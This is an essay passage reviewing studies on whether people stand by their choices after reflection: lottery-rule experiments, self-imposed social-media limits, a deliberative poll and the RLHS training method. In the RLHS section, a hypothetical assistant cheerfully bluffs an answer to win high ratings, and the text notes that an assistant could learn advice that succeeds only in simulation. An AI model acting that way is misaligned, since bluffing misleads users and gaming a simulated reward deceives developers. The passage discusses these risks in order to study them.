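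### Accepting the rule before breaking it

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching." Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced the preaching by having participants accept or reject general rules before any conflict arose. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which colored circles stood for lotteries. If they accepted a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them with real money at stake. Otherwise, they would make that choice themselves.

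Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A." People accepted these only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had picked to make people break the rules. One rule was that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice among the rest. For example, a participant might accept this rule, then choose a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but choose the 40% chance of $6 in another question that left out the $7 lottery. The participant later saw the rule and both choices on one screen, with a neutral explanation that the rule implied a different choice. They could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave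 everything alone.

Accepting a rule didn't make people any better at following it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time, and the rules they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way if asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
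| Ignore the removal of unwanted options | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference after mixing both lotteries with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All six rules** | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |
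| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which lotteries the researchers used. Two-fifths of the conflicts involved the rule about better chances. Ninety percent of participants accepted that rule, more than any other, yet people left almost half of their violations of it unchanged. Few people would defend taking worse odds for no reason, so many of those who kept their choices probably didn't see what was wrong with them.

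Some may also have been tired. In another version of the experiment, with more conflicts, people left 33% of them unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. An unchanged choice is therefore weak evidence that the person stands by it.

Ellis and Huang's participants broke the rule about mixing, which economists call independence, when they reversed their choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest that people would resolve about a third of such conflicts between a choice and the rule by changing the choice, and about a sixth by rejecting the rule. People differ too much for a designer to either correct or copy such reversals in everyone.

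### Pressure to please the experimenter

A participant who sees a rule and a choice that breaks it may guess that the experimenter wants the choice changed. The opposite rules give some idea of how much this matters. People who had accepted an opposite rule and then broken it changed their choice to fit it 20% of the time. When people resolved a conflict by changing only the rule or only the choice, they kept the rule 79% of the time for the standard rules and 36% for the opposite ones. So some people seem to go along with whatever rule they are shown, but that can't explain the whole result.

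Nielsen and Rehbeck found weaker evidence when they tested 500 people online on independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. The researchers attribute this partly to inattention, since online participants made noisier choices in general.

Another result from the same experiment is harder to explain that way. Participants also took a test of whether they could resist answers that seem right at first but are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If revising toward the rule were a sign of careful thought, the better reasoners should have done it more often. For independence, at least, I would not assume that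 the revised choice is wiser.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and described the same investment in several ways, such as two coin flips in a row or a list of the overall chances of each outcome. Later they showed each student pairs of choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Students had already chosen the same way in roughly half the pairs. Those who came back for a second session changed their choices in 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and 1.9% of the matching ones.

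This shows that people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. It doesn't rule out that the students wanted to look consistent, because students who wanted that would also leave the matching pairs alone and change the others.

The one rule that students kept breaking is better evidence against such pressure. Under this rule, an investment choice at 50 shouldn't depend on having turned down a safe investment at 35. Students broke it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, while violations of all the rules together fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Students who were only trying to please the researchers would probably have started following this rule too.

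### Corrected mistakes or new preferences

When students changed a choice, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% they chose the reason "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." When they kept conflicting choices, the most common reasons were that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices (57%) and that the options were equally good (25%).

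Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons for changing as support for the rule, since thinking harder may help people understand what they prefer. But the 38% could also have formed a preference during the session, as Infante and colleagues would expect of anyone whose preferences depend on context. In that case, data about their earlier choices could not have revealed it. They might still stand by that preference, which is what matters for the endorsement test.

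A preference that people stand by should also last over time. The 237 students who returned two to four weeks later repeated the whole procedure. Most faced new amounts of money, but among those who faced the same amounts, first choices matched across the two sessions 72.5% of the time and final choices 77.7%.

Reconsidering made students' choices much more coherent but only slightly more stable. Conflicts within a student's own choices fell by nearly two-thirds over the experiment, while disagreement between the two sessions was about a fifth lower for final choices than for first ones. A system that stored students' final choices from the first session would have been wrong about more than one in five of them a few weeks later, even though students had considered them with unusual care.

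### Limits people set on themselves

People can also object to their own behavior in advance by making it harder to do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured this in a randomized experiment on social media, reported in *Digital Addiction*. The experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and covered six platforms, according to their later policy brief.

The experiment had two interventions. The first temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The second let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. People who always did what they planned would not need such limits, so this effect suggests a problem with self-control.

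Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model of habits and self-control to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A feed ranked by engagement counts all of that use as success.

The estimate is a model-based average, so it can't show which posts filled the 31 minutes or which users would want that time back. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it also favors what people plan over what they choose in the moment. But someone might set a strict limit out of guilt on a Sunday night and have good reasons to ignore it by Wednesday.

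Still, setting a limit is an action, so it avoids the usual complaint that people who say they wish they scrolled less are only describing a nicer version of themselves. Demand for limits probably understates the problem, because people who don't expect to overuse an app won't ask for a limit on it. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control and pay little attention to how habits form.

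Armstrong and Mindermann identified the problem that different goals can fit the same behavior, and limits could also help to tell those goals apart. Suppose the nurse's assistant offers to block the listings site after nine o'clock, and she accepts and keeps the block for two months, although she could remove it at any time. It would then seem much less likely that she simply wants to see more listings.

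### A weekend of deliberation

Political opinions rarely contradict each other as clearly as lottery choices, so researchers usually offer participants information and discussion instead. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample of people answer a survey, learn about the issues, discuss them, and answer the survey again. "America in One Room" did this over four days in September 2019 with more than 500 registered voters from across the United States, who discussed five major national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

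The voters came away with less extreme views. Political Science Now summarizes the results of *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) as showing that people given unbiased information and genuine conversation are less likely to have extreme preferences.

This matters for personalization based on party membership, which was among the best predictors of political answers in the survey data. As an invented example, suppose 80% of one party and 20% of an equally large party support a policy. Guessing each person's answer from their party would be right 80% of the time. If deliberation moved the two figures to 65% and 35%, the same guess would be right only 65% of the time. Whenever discussion brings the parties closer together like this, party predicts people's answers after the discussion less well than their answers before it.

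In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues compared the participants with the control group again about a year later. The two groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote and in how they behaved at the election. The researchers attribute these differences to greater political engagement. According to a Stanford summary, *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, the participants most likely to show these differences had come to follow politics more.

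The moderate opinions themselves seem to have lasted less well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, reports that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and it includes a discussion question about why they "ultimately went back to their old views." A question for students with no figures is weak evidence, so the reversal is best treated as likely rather than measured.

If people did go back to their earlier views, it's hard to say which view was more their own. At home they returned to their usual news and friends, and probably forgot many of the facts they had learned. But the weekend's briefing materials and unusual mix of people may also have shaped their views. An assistant that had saved each participant's views on the last day would have their most informed answers, but a year later it might be following opinions they no longer held. It would do better to remind them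 of what they had concluded and why, and ask whether they still agreed.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Most users never tell an assistant how its advice worked out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to train a model without that feedback, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Evaluators judge an answer only after seeing a simulation of what happens when someone acts on it, and training rewards the model according to these judgments.

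Suppose the nurse asks whether the new job involves night shifts, and an assistant that doesn't know cheerfully says no. An evaluator who sees only this reply may give it 9 out of 10. Another evaluator also reads a simulated sequel, in which the nurse moves and has to work nights every other week, and gives the reply 2. An honest "I don't know, so ask the ward manager" might get 6 from the first evaluator and 8 from the second. Training on hindsight ratings instead of immediate ones would therefore favor the honest answer over the bluff.

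In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, *RLHS* reports that its training method gave users significantly higher utility than training on immediate feedback did, while user satisfaction remained high. There was also some evidence that training on one task helped with others. So pleasing users at the time doesn't always conflict with serving them later, at least when an AI consultant's advice leads to a fairly clear outcome.

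Simulated hindsight has two advantages over real hindsight. Users who never discover that they were misled can't report any regret, but a simulation can show the evaluator what they missed. A simulation can also reduce the role of luck, because it can average over many possible futures, while real hindsight reflects only one. For example, in 20 simulated futures where the nurse moves, she might rate the decision 8 in 18 of them and 2 in the other two, where the hospital closes her ward. The average is 7.4, which is higher than the 6 she would give to staying, the dull but safe choice.

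The value of this feedback depends on how realistic the simulated futures are, though. A simulator can probably get the night shifts right if it has the hospital's schedule, but it is much harder to predict whether the nurse would miss her parents after a year. If the simulator has little information about her, it will have to rely on how 34-year-old women usually feel about moving, and the supposed hindsight the assistant learns from would then be based on demographics. The assistant could also learn to give advice that works well only in the simulation.

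*RLHS* acknowledges the related limit that a simple query may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect. It suggests simulations that evolve with the context and the user's actions. Developers could also ask real users for their judgments some months later and compare them with the simulated ones. If the two agreed for apartment searches but not for career changes, developers would know where simulated hindsight could replace real hindsight.

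### Piecing the comparison together

No single experiment here tests demographics, stated values and behavior against what people say after reflection, so comparing the three means combining studies that had different participants and questions.

Nielsen and Rehbeck come closest to testing a stated principle against behavior. When the two conflicted, participants sided with the principle in 47% of cases and with their original choices in 13%. In most of the rest, they kept both and left the conflict unresolved. This clearly favors stated principles, but the principles tested were precise, and nearly all the participants had already accepted them. "Family first" is much vaguer. If the nurse's assistant pointed out that her evenings on the listings site seem to contradict her note, she could reply that a higher salary would pay for her parents' care, and change neither the note nor her behavior.

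The only evidence on demographics is indirect. It comes from the deliberative poll and concerns party, which is closer to a stated value than age or gender is. A direct test would record each person's demographics, stated values and behavior, and use each to predict their answers to new questions. It would then show people where their answers conflicted, along with some pairs that already matched, and ask the questions again a month later. Scoring the predictions against both the first and last answers would show whether the kind of information that best predicts what people say at first also best predicts what they say after a month.
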